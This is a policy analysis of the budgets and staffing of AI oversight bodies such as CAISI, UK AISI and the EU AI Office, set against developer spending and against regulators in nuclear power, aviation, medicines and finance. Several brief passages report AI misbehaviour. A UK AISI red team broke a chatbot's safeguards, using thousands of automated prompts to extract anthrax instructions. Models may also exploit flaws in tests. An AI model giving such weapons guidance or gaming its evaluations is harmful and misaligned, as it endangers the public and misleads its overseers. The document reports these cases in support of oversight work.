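The newspaper published its £360 million figure in May, five months before the Treasury announced the new £120 million. The four-year plan and the new money do add up to exactly £360 million, but the match is a coincidence unless someone told the reporters about the money before ministers announced it.

The same New York Times article gives no period for the £360 million, about $480 million, but compares it with the roughly $10 million that CAISI would receive "this year". The resulting ratio of 48 to one overstates the difference between British and US annual budgets. UK AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 was worth about $88 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million, which is consistent with Transformer's statement that the institute has almost six times the funding.

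The Treasury's announcement could also mislead because its "AI Security" heading covers more than the institute's £120 million. It includes £165 million for biosecurity, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. A person could honestly describe the total as £415 million for AI security, but less than a third of it pays for testing AI models and setting standards for them.

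### The EU AI Office's budget

The available figure for the EU AI Office is €46.5 million, or about $55 million. Transformer took it from CFG and did not state what period it covers.

The office's funding of about €46.5 million comes to €372,000 for each of the 125 people it had in 2025, several times the salaries it offers. Either the money covers more than one year or much of it goes to non-staff expenses such as outside contracts and computing. If it covers two years, the office's annual budget is only about €23 million.

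The figure also seems to cover the whole office, although only about half of the staff, 71 of 140, worked in the safety and compliance units in mid-2026. If the budget were split in proportion to staff, enforcing the rules on general-purpose models would account for about €24 million of the €46.5 million. This estimate is crude because testing models probably costs more per person than writing policy.

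The table uses the exchange rates implied by The New York Times for sterling and by Transformer for the euro.

| Oversight body and period | Amount | In dollars | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, appropriation | $10 million | $10 million | A ceiling on what NIST may spend |
| CAISI, fiscal 2026, with half the loan | $15 million | $15 million | Possible repayment |
| CAISI, fiscal 2027, request | $27 million | $27 million | Apparently not enacted by mid-November 2026 |
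| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million | $88 million | Planned spending |
| UK AISI, 2026/27 | £60 million | $80 million | Excludes any share of the new £120 million |
| EU AI Office, period unclear | €46.5 million | $55 million | Apparently covers the whole office |

### The AI Index comparison

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares $20.4 billion of US public money for AI between 2013 and 2024 with $285.9 billion of US private investment in 2025, and concludes that public investment is modest. The ratio of the two figures is one to 14. Readers could easily mistake this comparison of investment for a measure of oversight.

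The public figure covers twelve years and the private figure covers only one, which makes the gap look much smaller than it is. Private investment in 2025 was 49 times the roughly $5.9 billion that the government committed in 2024, although this comparison still uses two different years.

Very little of this public money relates to overseeing developers. Grants make up $15.9 billion of the total, contracts $3.9 billion, and more flexible agreements about $650 million. Grants mostly pay for research, and contracts buy AI systems and services for government departments. The total also leaves out much of the cost of oversight because agencies don't pay their own staff through grants or contracts, so doubling salaries at CAISI, for example, would not change it.

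The private investment figure is an imperfect measure of developer spending too. Companies may take years to spend what investors give them, and a company that pays its costs from revenue can spend a great deal without any new investment. The figure also covers the whole AI industry, including many firms that will never build a frontier model. The ratio of CAISI's $15 million to this figure is one to 19,000, but that ratio is almost no help in judging whether CAISI can test a particular company's model.

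Stanford HAI is measuring how much governments invest in AI, so the grants belong in its total. Citing that total as evidence about regulators would be a mistake.

### Scaling by the size of government

A comparison between countries can allow for the fact that some governments are much larger than others. The method is to take one country's oversight budget and multiply it by the ratio of the two governments' total spending:

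scaled US budget = UK AISI's budget × (US government spending / UK government spending)

The Institute for Progress used this reasoning to estimate that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to an AI evaluation center as the UK does. That would be more than 50 times CAISI's budget for fiscal 2026.

The $850 million estimate looks too high. UK AISI's budget for 2025/26 was about $88 million, so scaling it to $850 million requires a US government budget almost ten times the size of Britain's. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year and the UK government about £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion. The US figure is about four times as large, which gives a scaled budget of roughly $350 million. The think tank doesn't show in its text how it reached $850 million, and it may have used different budgets. Adding American state and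 local spending would be defensible, since the British total includes schools and most health care, but it probably wouldn't raise the result to $850 million.

Even a correct calculation measures how high a priority a government gives the work, not how much the work costs. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons takes about the same effort in London as in Washington. A country whose government is a two-hundredth the size of Britain's would match the British rate by spending £300,000 a year. That would cover two salaries of £145,000, the top pay for UK AISI staff below its senior leaders, and almost nothing else. By this measure the small country would have no gap, although it could hardly test anything.

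In the American case, the scaled figure is too high. The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI's full list of tasks would cost $84 million a year, a tenth of the institute's own scaled figure. A better argument for the US to spend more than Britain is that several of the main frontier developers are American companies, so the US government is better placed than any other to act on what its testers find, largely regardless of its budget.

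### How to read one to several hundred

Suppose that a developer's total spending is 300 times UK AISI's budget. What this ratio shows about the capacity gap depends largely on what the developer buys. Frontier developers spend most of their money on computing power, both to train models and to run them for customers. If the hypothetical developer spends $18 billion of its $24 billion this way, the remaining $6 billion is 75 times the institute's budget. If it then doubles its spending on computing power, its total spending rises to 525 times the institute's budget. The institute may have more capable models to test as a result, but its staff and testing methods are no worse than before.

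Checking a model also usually takes far less computing power than building one. A red team at UK AISI, which simulates attacks on AI systems, got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax by using an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. The New York Times also reported that the team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This kind of testing doesn't require data centres like the developer's, although some tests need much more computing power than others.

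Developers pay more per person than regulators do, so the gap in spending is wider than the gap in staff. Many of UK AISI's staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. If an engineer who would cost a developer $2 million a year accepts $200,000 from the institute, the developer spends ten times as much for the same skill. The hypothetical developer spends 300 times as much as the institute but outnumbers its roughly 100 technical staff by only 20 to one.

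A very low ratio does limit what an oversight body can do. A body with $80 million a year can't train a frontier model, so it can't repeat a developer's training with one change to find out what caused a dangerous ability. It has to rely on what the company tells it, and UK AISI's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained. A body with that budget also can't match the highest private salaries for more than a handful of people.

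The trend in the ratio may be more useful than its level, provided that both sides keep the same definitions from year to year. Britain's original plan held UK AISI's budget at £60 million a year until 2029/30. If the hypothetical developer's research spending doubled each year from $16 billion, the ratio for research would go from one to 200 in 2026/27 to one to 1,600 three years later. Part of that change would reflect the price and quantity of chips. But if the developer also released more models each year, a flat budget would leave UK AISI less time to examine each one.

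Gifts from developers can make the ratio look better while weakening the oversight body. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. At face value, the full £200 million in credits is more than three years of UK AISI's original budget, though the credits presumably cost the companies less to supply. The lab does not oversee developers, so the gift raises few of the concerns that a gift to a testing body would. If UK AISI accepted £60 million a year in credits from the developers it tests, *K* would rise by that amount and *R* would double, but the institute would rely on those developers for half its resources.

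## Estimating the staff and money a mandate requires

The workload method estimates the resources an oversight body needs to carry out its mandate. An estimator lists the tasks that a law or policy gives the body, works out how much labour each task takes, and converts the total into staff and money. A budget ratio can show that a developer spends 300 times as much as UK AISI, but not how much money UK AISI needs.

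### From tasks to full-time equivalents

Suppose a task comes up *n* times a year and takes *h* hours each time. If one person working full time supplies *H* hours a year, the body needs:

FTE = (*n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₂*h*₂ + ...) / *H*

*H* is perhaps 1,600 after holidays, sick leave and training. In the table, the hypothetical regulator that must evaluate four models a year, with ten people on each, has two more duties. All the numbers are invented.

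| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate a model | 4 | 16,000 | 40 |
| Review a developer's safety report | 40 | 400 | 10 |
| Investigate a serious incident | 20 | 400 | 5 |
| Total | | | 55 |

The regulator's 40 technical staff can handle the evaluations, but the whole mandate needs 55 FTE, 15 more than the regulator has. That figure excludes managers, personnel officers and other support staff. Adding one of them for every eight people doing the tasks brings the total to about 62 FTE. The estimator then multiplies that total by the full cost of employing one person and adds overhead and the cost of outside contracts and computing power.

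The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress, uses a simple version of this method. One bill would have had NIST develop a process for tracking AI security incidents, among other things. CBO estimated in *H.R. 9720* (2024) that NIST would need three employees at $250,000 each. For another bill, on voluntary guidelines for developing and assessing AI systems, CBO (2024) expected NIST to need one person at $270,000. CBO has no stake in the size of NIST, but it based its estimate of three employees on a comparison with similar requirements. Most workload estimates probably depend on such comparisons at some point, because few people have timed the work.

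Germany's plans for enforcing the EU AI Act show how much the estimate depends on which body gets the tasks. An early draft of the law by the economics and justice ministries, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*, gave the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy, 99.7 posts for the tasks and 29.3 for support. A draft from September 2025, which Gardhouse and colleagues cite, still proposed 100 full-time equivalents. But the bill the federal government sent to parliament in March 2026, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), has only 33.2 posts for the tasks and 9.8 for support.

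Much of that reduction probably reflects work that moved elsewhere. The March bill adds 26 posts at three other federal bodies, for which the early draft gave no staffing estimates. It also makes state authorities responsible for AI systems that the states' own public bodies use. The government expects the law to cost public administration €49 million a year, of which €33 million falls on the states and municipalities. Comparing only the Federal Network Agency's posts, which fell by two-thirds, would therefore probably overstate the drop in the work needed to enforce the Act.

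### The $84 million estimate for CAISI

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has published a detailed estimate of CAISI's workload, which its newsletter credits to Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis (IFP, 2026). They took CAISI's tasks from the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce secretary's announcement of the center, and grouped them into four workstreams. To estimate the staff needed, they spoke with members of leading evaluation organisations and looked at staffing in bodies such as UK AISI.

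The table gives their cost for each workstream. The last column divides it by $350,000, their approximate full cost of one technical FTE.

| Workstream | Cost per year | Approximate FTE |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
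| Total | $52.0 million | 149 |

The $350,000 estimate starts from a salary of $195,200, the top of the regular federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. The think tank multiplies this by 1.8 because NIST's internal operations cost about 1.8 times what it pays in salaries. The think tank acknowledges that using the same rate for everyone overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

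Getting from $52 million to the full budget takes several additions. The think tank allows one support person for every six to ten technical staff and adds 10 percent for other overhead. It then adds contracts and grants at 10 percent of the resulting sum, and computing power at 8 percent of the same sum:

total = ($52.0 million + support staff) × 1.10 × 1.18

With one support person for every ten people in the workstreams, support costs $5.2 million and the total is $74.2 million. With one for every six, support costs $8.7 million and the total is $78.7 million. The published total is $84 million, so the stated additions leave about $5 million to $10 million unexplained. Reaching $84 million would take about 36 support staff, or one for every four people in the workstreams. The think tank may have applied its ratio twice, for example to leadership and then to operations. At eight to one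 each time, that would give 37 support staff and a total of $84.4 million, but this is a guess. The think tank calls the total "at least" $84 million in its summary and "up to" $84 million in its appendix.

The estimate may count some overhead twice, because the multiplier of 1.8 already covers NIST's internal operating costs. Removing the separate 10 percent would lower the total to $76 million.

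Other assumptions matter more. The $84 million consists of about $71.2 million for staff and overhead, $7.1 million for contracts and grants, and $5.7 million for computing. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the think tank's percentages for everything else.

| Changed assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|
| None | $84 million |
| CBO's $250,000 per employee | $60 million |
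| Computing costs three times as much | $95 million |
| Average salary of $270,000, the middle of METR's range for technical roles | $116 million |
| Computing costs ten times as much | $135 million |

The allowance for computing is the hardest to defend. Because it is a percentage of staff costs, a pay rise for the whole center would increase its computing budget even if it ran no more tests. The computing a testing body needs depends on how many models it tests and how thoroughly it tests each one. Gardhouse and colleagues cite March 2026 work by UK AISI, which found that AI systems succeeded at more cyber tasks when evaluators spent more on the tests. A testing body that saves money on computing could therefore underestimate what a model can do.

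In two other estimates, equipment makes up a much larger share of the total. The German bill gives the Federal Network Agency €6.3 million a year mainly for IT, a regulatory sandbox and a connection to an EU database, and €6.2 million for the staff who do the tasks and their overheads. In the United States, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities. It would cost $67 million to $155 million a year to run and another $155 million to $275 million to set up. Spreading the set-up cost over five years would bring the annual cost to between $98 million and $210 million.

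### Three proposals for the EU AI Office

The best-known staffing proposals for the AI Office are round numbers, and at least two of them rest mainly on judgement.

In *Getting serious about AI rules* (December 2024), Voss called for more than 200 staff in the AI Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. He relied partly on his comparison with the UK institute, which was larger but had no law to implement. He also pointed out that the Commission had promised a team of 200 for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Voss named the kinds of expertise the office would need but did not estimate its workload, so his figure is essentially based on comparison with peers.

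The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice proposed 100 FTE for the safety unit and 200 for everyone implementing the AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. The code is voluntary and explains how developers can comply with the rules on general-purpose models. Its drafters included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Their opinion deserves some weight because they wrote much of what the office now has to check. But the proposal, as Gardhouse and colleagues report it, doesn't break these totals down into tasks or hours.

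Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph reports that the think tank judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. This sounds closer to a workload estimate than Voss's argument does, but Christoph does not give the tasks or hours a legislator would need to check the number.

Politis counted 71 people in the compliance and safety units. If all three proposals cover roughly those units, the office is about 90 people short of Pour Demain's figure and 130 short of the other two. The safety unit alone has "over 40" staff, almost 60 short of the drafters' 100.

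The Commission's own plan to hire 53 more people, which MLex reported, is easier to connect to tasks. But this figure covers only additional duties, so it does not show how many people the office needs in total.

A full workload estimate for the office would have to combine duties that developers trigger with work that the office chooses to do. Developers of models with systemic risk must notify the office when they expect a model in training to cross the relevant threshold. Under the code, they also submit a safety framework and a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed the code, so the office can predict roughly how many documents will arrive and record how long each takes to read. It has much more freedom over evaluations, because the Act allows them in certain circumstances without setting a number. If an evaluation takes ten people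 a year, increasing staff from 160 to 200 would allow four more evaluations a year. The right staffing level therefore depends on whether those extra evaluations are worth having.

### Why Obernolte withdrew $100 million

US Representative Jay Obernolte ran into the same difficulty with his bill to write CAISI into law. At the House Science Committee's session in June, he argued that the bill's $20 million a year would be too little for the center's responsibilities, but he withdrew his $100 million amendment because he did not have an exact figure. According to Roll Call, he expected to have a better idea of the right amount by the time the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more than $20 million but did not want the funding level to endanger the bill.

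Transformer gives a different account, citing two unnamed sources who said the House rule on funding ceilings stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call's report from the session is probably more reliable on what happened there, though the rule may have influenced Obernolte's decision.

In July he argued for the number again, telling the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that CAISI would need "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kratsios agreed that the center could use more resources but did not endorse an amount. The senior Democrat on the committee, Zoe Lofgren, had already said she would have supported the amendment.

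Obernolte's $100 million is close to the Institute for Progress's $84 million, but he did not list tasks and their costs to support it. The same sum appears in the Great American AI Act, a broader draft bill that he wrote with Representative Lori Trahan. According to Transformer, that draft would also have CAISI license and oversee the organisations that audit AI models. The $100 million may therefore have been meant to cover more work than the committee's bill requires.

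Obernolte also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on "critical technical experts", again because the right number was unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) lets the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 such people outside the normal rules on federal appointments and pay. The Institute for Progress expects that CAISI will need to pay its senior researchers and team leaders more than the regular federal maximum. Fifteen exceptions would cover about one in ten of the 149 people in the four workstreams. A larger budget might not buy much more expertise if the limit stayed in place.

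### Vague mandates and growing workloads

The bill also shows why Obernolte could not get an exact figure. CAISI would have to evaluate "covered frontier systems" from the United States and from foreign adversaries, but the center's director would define that term within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The director could also add any other AI system that seemed relevant and take any other action that seemed necessary. A cost estimate made before the director defines the term would therefore depend mostly on a guess about the definition. If the definition covered five models a year, and each evaluation took ten people, the center would need 50 evaluators. If the definition covered 30 models, the center would need 300.

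The Institute for Progress faced a similar problem when it estimated the cost of CAISI's work. The AI Action Plan recommends actions to agencies without legally requiring them, so there is room to disagree about how much CAISI must do. The institute therefore priced two versions of the center. A "limited" center would cost $26 million a year and check new American and foreign models for the most serious risks. It would meet outside groups only twice a year and would not have the staff to run AI hackathons or help protect companies' AI secrets from theft. A center that carried out every task would cost $84 million, more than three times as much. Both are reasonable readings of the plan. The president's request of $27 million for fiscal 2027 is close to the cost of the limited center, so a legislator who thinks the limited list is enough could conclude that the request leaves no gap.

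The people who publish these estimates often want a larger body. The Institute for Progress describes its $84 million as an "exceptional return on investment", FAS presents its figures in a proposal to expand CAISI, and Voss was campaigning for a bigger AI Office. An estimator who wants that outcome can raise the total without inventing tasks. Assuming that each evaluation takes 12 people rather than eight increases the staff for evaluations by half, and few readers could tell which number is right. Governments can have the opposite incentive, since someone has to fund every post that a ministry adds to a bill.

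A published estimate can be useful despite the bias. The Institute for Progress lists its workstreams and rates, so a critic can change one and recalculate the total, which is impossible with Voss's 200. Some of the institute's choices also keep the total down. It assigns few people to tests of general ability because companies already do those well, and it expects other agencies to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Records of past work would be a better check. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so it should be able to estimate how many hours each took. If it gave those figures to CBO, Congress could have an estimate from an office with nothing to gain from a larger center.

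Even a good estimate goes out of date as developers release more models. The think tank notes that the administration prepared its $27 million request before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed a large jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. Each evaluation can also take longer as models improve. Evaluators have to experiment with the software around a model to bring out its full abilities, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or exploited a flaw in the test.

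The Institute for Progress assumes that a finished set of tests can run for many years before it needs major changes, so the engineers who built it can move on to other work. This seems optimistic, because once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer show which of them is more dangerous, and someone has to write a harder one. Developing evaluations and standards accounts for 70 of the 149 people in the workstreams, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of those 70 CAISI can reassign.

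AI tools could reduce the hours each evaluation takes, but perhaps not quickly enough to offset growth in the number of models. Suppose the number of models the hypothetical regulator must evaluate grows by 50 percent a year, while better tools cut the labour for each evaluation by 20 percent a year. The workload then grows by 20 percent a year (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), and after three years the regulator would need 69 people instead of its original 40. If the tools cut the labour by 40 percent a year instead, it would need only 29. The German government has allowed for such changes by providing for a review of its law, after which it may adjust the number of posts.

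## Staffing and funding ratios in nuclear power, aviation, medicines and finance

Nobody has long records of how much work it takes to oversee a frontier AI developer, but governments have overseen reactors, aircraft, medicines and banks for decades. Researchers can estimate the staff or funding an AI regulator would need by dividing an older regulator's staff or budget by the number of things it oversees, then multiplying the result by the number of AI developers or models.

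A cruder method compares whole agencies. *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that if AI becomes part of critical products and services, governing it will probably take resources of the same order of magnitude as other essential sectors' regulators have. It listed seven British regulators, whose staff in 2022 ranged from 336 full-time equivalents at the rail and road regulator to 2,945 at the Food Standards Agency. Their annual revenue or spending was between £36 million and £154 million. The briefing compared these figures with the £100 million that the government had committed over 18 months to the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became UK AISI.

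The taskforce's funding came to about £67 million a year, almost twice what the rail and road regulator had, but UK AISI's staff of about 250 in August 2025 was smaller than that of any of the seven regulators. The Food Standards Agency's £100 million works out at £34,000 per FTE, which would hardly cover salaries, so its funding and staff figures probably cover different parts of its work.

"The same order of magnitude" is a loose standard too, since the largest of the seven regulators has almost nine times the staff of the smallest. The list also doesn't show how much each regulator has to oversee. The food regulator's field includes restaurants and abattoirs across the country, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Dividing staff by the number of things overseen corrects for this if those things are easy to count.

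### Nuclear power: staff and fees per reactor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. The reactor is the natural unit for a staffing ratio because each one is large, separately licensed and easy to identify. NRC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* gives 1,380 FTE for work on operating reactors in fiscal 2026. With 95 power reactors, that is 14.5 FTE per reactor. The 1,380 also covers 29 research reactors and similar facilities, which account for only about 30 FTE.

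Counting different staff from the same budget gives very different ratios. The whole agency has 2,802 FTE, or 29 per reactor, but many of those people work on fuel factories, nuclear waste or radioactive materials in hospitals. The budget line for overseeing reactors, which leaves out licensing and research, has 485 FTE, or five per reactor. For fiscal 2027 the NRC requests 280 FTE for inspections at power reactors, or three per reactor. The figure of 14.5 is probably the best one to use for AI, because a new regulator would also have to write rules and do research.

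Companies that hold NRC licences pay for most of this work. Fees cover $819 million of the agency's $971 million budget for fiscal 2026, or 84 percent. Under its fee rule in the Federal Register (2026), the NRC assigns $682.4 million of its budget to operating power reactors. It then subtracts the $158.6 million it expects to bill for specific services, such as reviewing an owner's application, at $337 per staff hour. After small adjustments, it divides the remaining $527.6 million equally among the 95 reactors, which gives an annual fee of $5.55 million each.

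Fees are a poor guide to changes in capacity. Between fiscal 2025 and 2026, the annual fee per reactor rose by 4 percent while the budgeted staff for operating reactors fell by 8 percent. Part of the extra money was for construction work connected with an office move. The hourly rate also rose, from $318 to $337, mainly because the agency was spreading its overheads over fewer staff.

According to the fee rule, the NRC expects each full-time employee to do 1,481 hours of direct work a year, after leave, training and general administration. At that rate, the hypothetical regulator with 88,000 hours of work would need 59 FTE, rather than the 55 it needed at 1,600 hours each.

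### Resident inspectors

The NRC posts at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant. Each works full time on that plant and has an office there, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector*. They watch maintenance and tests, walk through the plant to check its equipment, and read the company's records of how it fixed earlier faults. Because many plants have more than one reactor, two inspectors per plant averages just over one per reactor.

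A plant can keep the same number of inspectors while receiving less inspection. In March 2026 the NRC voted to scale back its inspection programme. Together with other changes, some still proposals, this cuts routine inspection hours by 38 percent, according to NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), but every plant keeps its two resident inspectors. The agency justified the cuts by citing 25 years of results that showed which inspections took a lot of work and rarely found anything, though a law and a presidential order also required it to economise.

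The NRC also has trouble filling these jobs. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the commission's decision to let resident inspectors stay at one plant for up to ten years instead of seven, because of "continued difficulty" in staffing the programme. The limit exists to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. Extending it helps the NRC keep two inspectors at each plant but may make them less independent.

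A regulator can also have fewer staff than its budget funds. In fiscal 2025 Congress funded 2,921 FTE at the NRC, which used 2,809. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirements. The figure of 14.5 FTE per reactor comes from a budget, so the real figure could be lower. Congress had given the NRC three new powers to help it hire and keep staff, but by July 2026 the agency had used only one, to pay bonuses totalling $335,000 to 18 employees.

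### Aviation: company employees who certify for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. Taxes on tickets and fuel fund most of the agency's work. But the FAA authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking, and the manufacturers pay their salaries. The natural staffing ratio is therefore the number of FAA staff to the number of company employees who certify on the agency's behalf.

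A manufacturer seeking certification for a new aircraft design first proposes which safety rules apply and how it will show that the aircraft meets each one. The FAA agrees on a plan with the company, decides which findings of compliance its own engineers will make, and leaves the rest to a special unit inside the company. The unit's members work for the manufacturer, but they act for the FAA and apply its rules when they approve a drawing or a test result. The FAA approves the unit's procedures, audits its work and can take its authority away. For a new type of aircraft, the FAA issues the final certificate itself.

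In 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an international panel of aviation authorities examined this arrangement. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing's unit had about 45 people, and the unit had about 1,500, or about 33 for each FAA employee. The ratio may have changed since then, partly because Congress tightened the system in 2020.

The ratio mostly measures how far the FAA relies on Boeing. If Boeing halved its unit to 750 people, the ratio would improve to one to 17, even though fewer people would be checking aircraft. Total staff would not be a good substitute, because totals such as the British Civil Aviation Authority's 1,270 full-time equivalents, from the Ada Lovelace Institute's list, include people who work on consumer protection, security and the environment.

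### Medicines: reviewers and user fees

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can market it in the United States. The company runs the clinical trials, and the FDA's reviewers judge the evidence. The natural ratio is reviewers per application, but it is difficult to calculate because an application needs physicians, statisticians, chemists and other specialists, most of whom work on several applications at once. Counting everyone who worked on an application would greatly exaggerate the effort, so an accurate ratio requires records of their hours.

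Company fees provide a rough substitute. In fiscal 2026 a company paid about $4.7 million to submit a new drug application with clinical data. By law, application fees are meant to raise a fifth of the programme's fee revenue, and annual fees on drugs already on the market raise the rest, so the FDA collects about $23 million in fees for every full application fee. At $350,000 per FTE, the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISI, that would pay for 67 people for a year, and the application fee alone would pay for 13.

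Neither number is a count of reviewers. The fees also pay for advice to companies before and during trials, reviews of changes to existing drugs, and computer systems. Taxes also pay for some of the reviewing. The true number of reviewer-years per application could be well below 67, but 67 gives a better idea of what it costs to maintain an organisation that can do such reviews.

User fees may also give companies influence over their regulator. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, cites a 2022 estimate that fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates the fees and their use with the industry every five years. Companies then receive regular reports on how the FDA spent the money and whether it met its deadlines. The institute argues that this makes the FDA answerable to the companies it reviews and significantly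 weakens the agency.

Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, a study of British regulation for the Ada Lovelace Institute, found similar problems at the medicines regulator, which also gets most of its money from industry. The government had cut its contribution, which left the regulator more exposed to pressure for quick approvals. Interviewees said this could let drugs onto the market without enough scrutiny. A regulator could therefore have plenty of reviewers for each application but too little independence to use them well.

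How a regulator charges the industry probably matters as much as the percentage of its budget that comes from fees. By these figures, the NRC depends on fees more than the FDA does, but most of its money from reactors comes from an annual charge that every owner must pay. A regulator that relies on application fees loses income when companies stop applying, so it has a reason to please them. Annual charges reduce this pressure but don't remove it, because the industry can still lobby the legislature. Congress has capped the NRC's annual fee per reactor at its 2015 level plus inflation, which is now $6.54 million.

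### Finance: examiners assigned to one bank

The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own the largest American banks, so the natural staffing ratio is examiners per large bank. In 2014 it had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest. These companies pay levies that fund much of their supervision.

Such a team spends most of its time reading reports from the bank, some of which arrive daily. Its members also meet the bank's managers regularly and ask how the managers reached particular decisions. They mainly judge whether the bank manages its risks well and look at the underlying data when something seems wrong or especially important. Because they deal with only one firm, they get to know its systems, habits and people in a way that a visiting inspector can't.

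Examiners permanently assigned to a bank can work from outside it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, tends to station examiners at the largest banks, while British regulators tend to work from their own offices. Most of a bank's important information is in documents and data, which examiners can read anywhere. The same is largely true of an AI developer, although people testing an unreleased model may have to work at the company to keep the model secure.

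The figure of 15 to 20 understates the total effort, because other agencies examine parts of the same banking groups and some specialists work across several banks. The ratio also applies only to the very largest banks, and Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, was not one of them.

Agency totals are especially misleading in finance. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has 263 authorised posts for 2026. Dividing that total by the number of large European banks would be a mistake, because the EBA mainly writes rules and coordinates other supervisors, while the European Central Bank and national authorities examine the banks. The ten fee-funded posts in its staffing plan for the EU's law on digital resilience in finance are more relevant to AI. That law brings the most important technology suppliers, such as cloud companies, under European oversight. Two other EU authorities share this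 work, so the ten posts are only part of the staff assigned to it.

### The ratios and what they imply for AI

The table brings these ratios together. The FDA figures are estimates from fees, and the aviation and banking figures are old.

| Industry | Numerator | Denominator | Year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1,380 NRC FTE for operating reactors | 95 reactors | Fiscal 2026 | 14.5 FTE per reactor |
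| Nuclear power | At least two resident inspectors | One plant | 2026 | At least 2 per plant |
| Nuclear power | $527.6 million in annual fees | 95 reactors | Fiscal 2026 | $5.55 million per reactor |
| Aviation | 45 FAA staff overseeing Boeing's unit | 1,500 people in the unit | 2019 | 1 to 33 |
| Medicines | $4.7 million application fee, at $350,000 per FTE | One application | Fiscal 2026 | 13 FTE per application |
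| Medicines | $23 million in all fees, at $350,000 per FTE | One application | Fiscal 2026 | 67 FTE per application |
| Finance | 15 to 20 Federal Reserve staff | One of the eight largest banking groups | 2014 | 15 to 20 per group |

To apply these ratios to frontier AI, suppose a regulator oversees five developers with 30 covered models in total, ten of them new each year. Suppose also that each developer has 100 employees who could certify models on the regulator's behalf.

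| Ratio | Applied to | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 5 developers | 10 |
| FAA staff to company certifiers | 500 company employees | 15 |
| NRC staff per reactor | 5 developers | 73 |
| Federal Reserve team per bank | 5 developers | 75 to 100 |
| FDA, application fee only | 10 new models | 130 |
| NRC staff per reactor | 30 models | 436 |
| FDA, all fees | 10 new models | 670 |

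The largest staffing figure implied by these ratios is 67 times the smallest. The AI Office had 71 people in its safety and compliance units in July 2026. That is more than four times what the aviation ratio implies, almost exactly what the NRC ratio implies for five developers, and about a ninth of the higher FDA figure. Because the range is so wide, someone who already has a number in mind can probably find an industry whose ratio supports it.

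The ratios vary widely partly because they compare different things. Resident inspectors are only a small part of the NRC's staff and rely on engineers, researchers and lawyers elsewhere in the agency. The aviation figure covers a single FAA office and excludes the people who write the agency's rules. Without the resident inspector and aviation figures, and the partial figure for FDA application fees, the range narrows to between 73 and 670, which is still a ninefold difference.

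The NRC ratio alone gives 73 or 436, depending on whether a developer or a model counts as the equivalent of a reactor. Neither choice is clearly right. A reactor has a fixed location and a licence, but a developer may release a large model, two smaller versions and an update within a few months. Counting these as four models rather than one quadruples the regulator's apparent staffing need, even though much of the testing may overlap.

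The bank ratio is probably the best fit for day-to-day supervision of frontier AI, because there are few developers, each is large and complicated, and the risks can change with each product launch. But the Federal Reserve's teams don't have to invent ways to test a new kind of product, so an AI regulator would need testers and researchers as well as the 75 to 100 supervisors.

The funding estimates have a similar spread. The NRC's annual fee would raise $28 million if charged to each of five developers, or $167 million if charged for each of 30 models. The lower figure is close to the $27 million the president requested for CAISI, and the higher is about twice the Institute for Progress's $84 million. Even the higher figure would cost the five developers an average of only $33 million a year each, or 0.14 percent of the hypothetical developer's $24 billion in spending.

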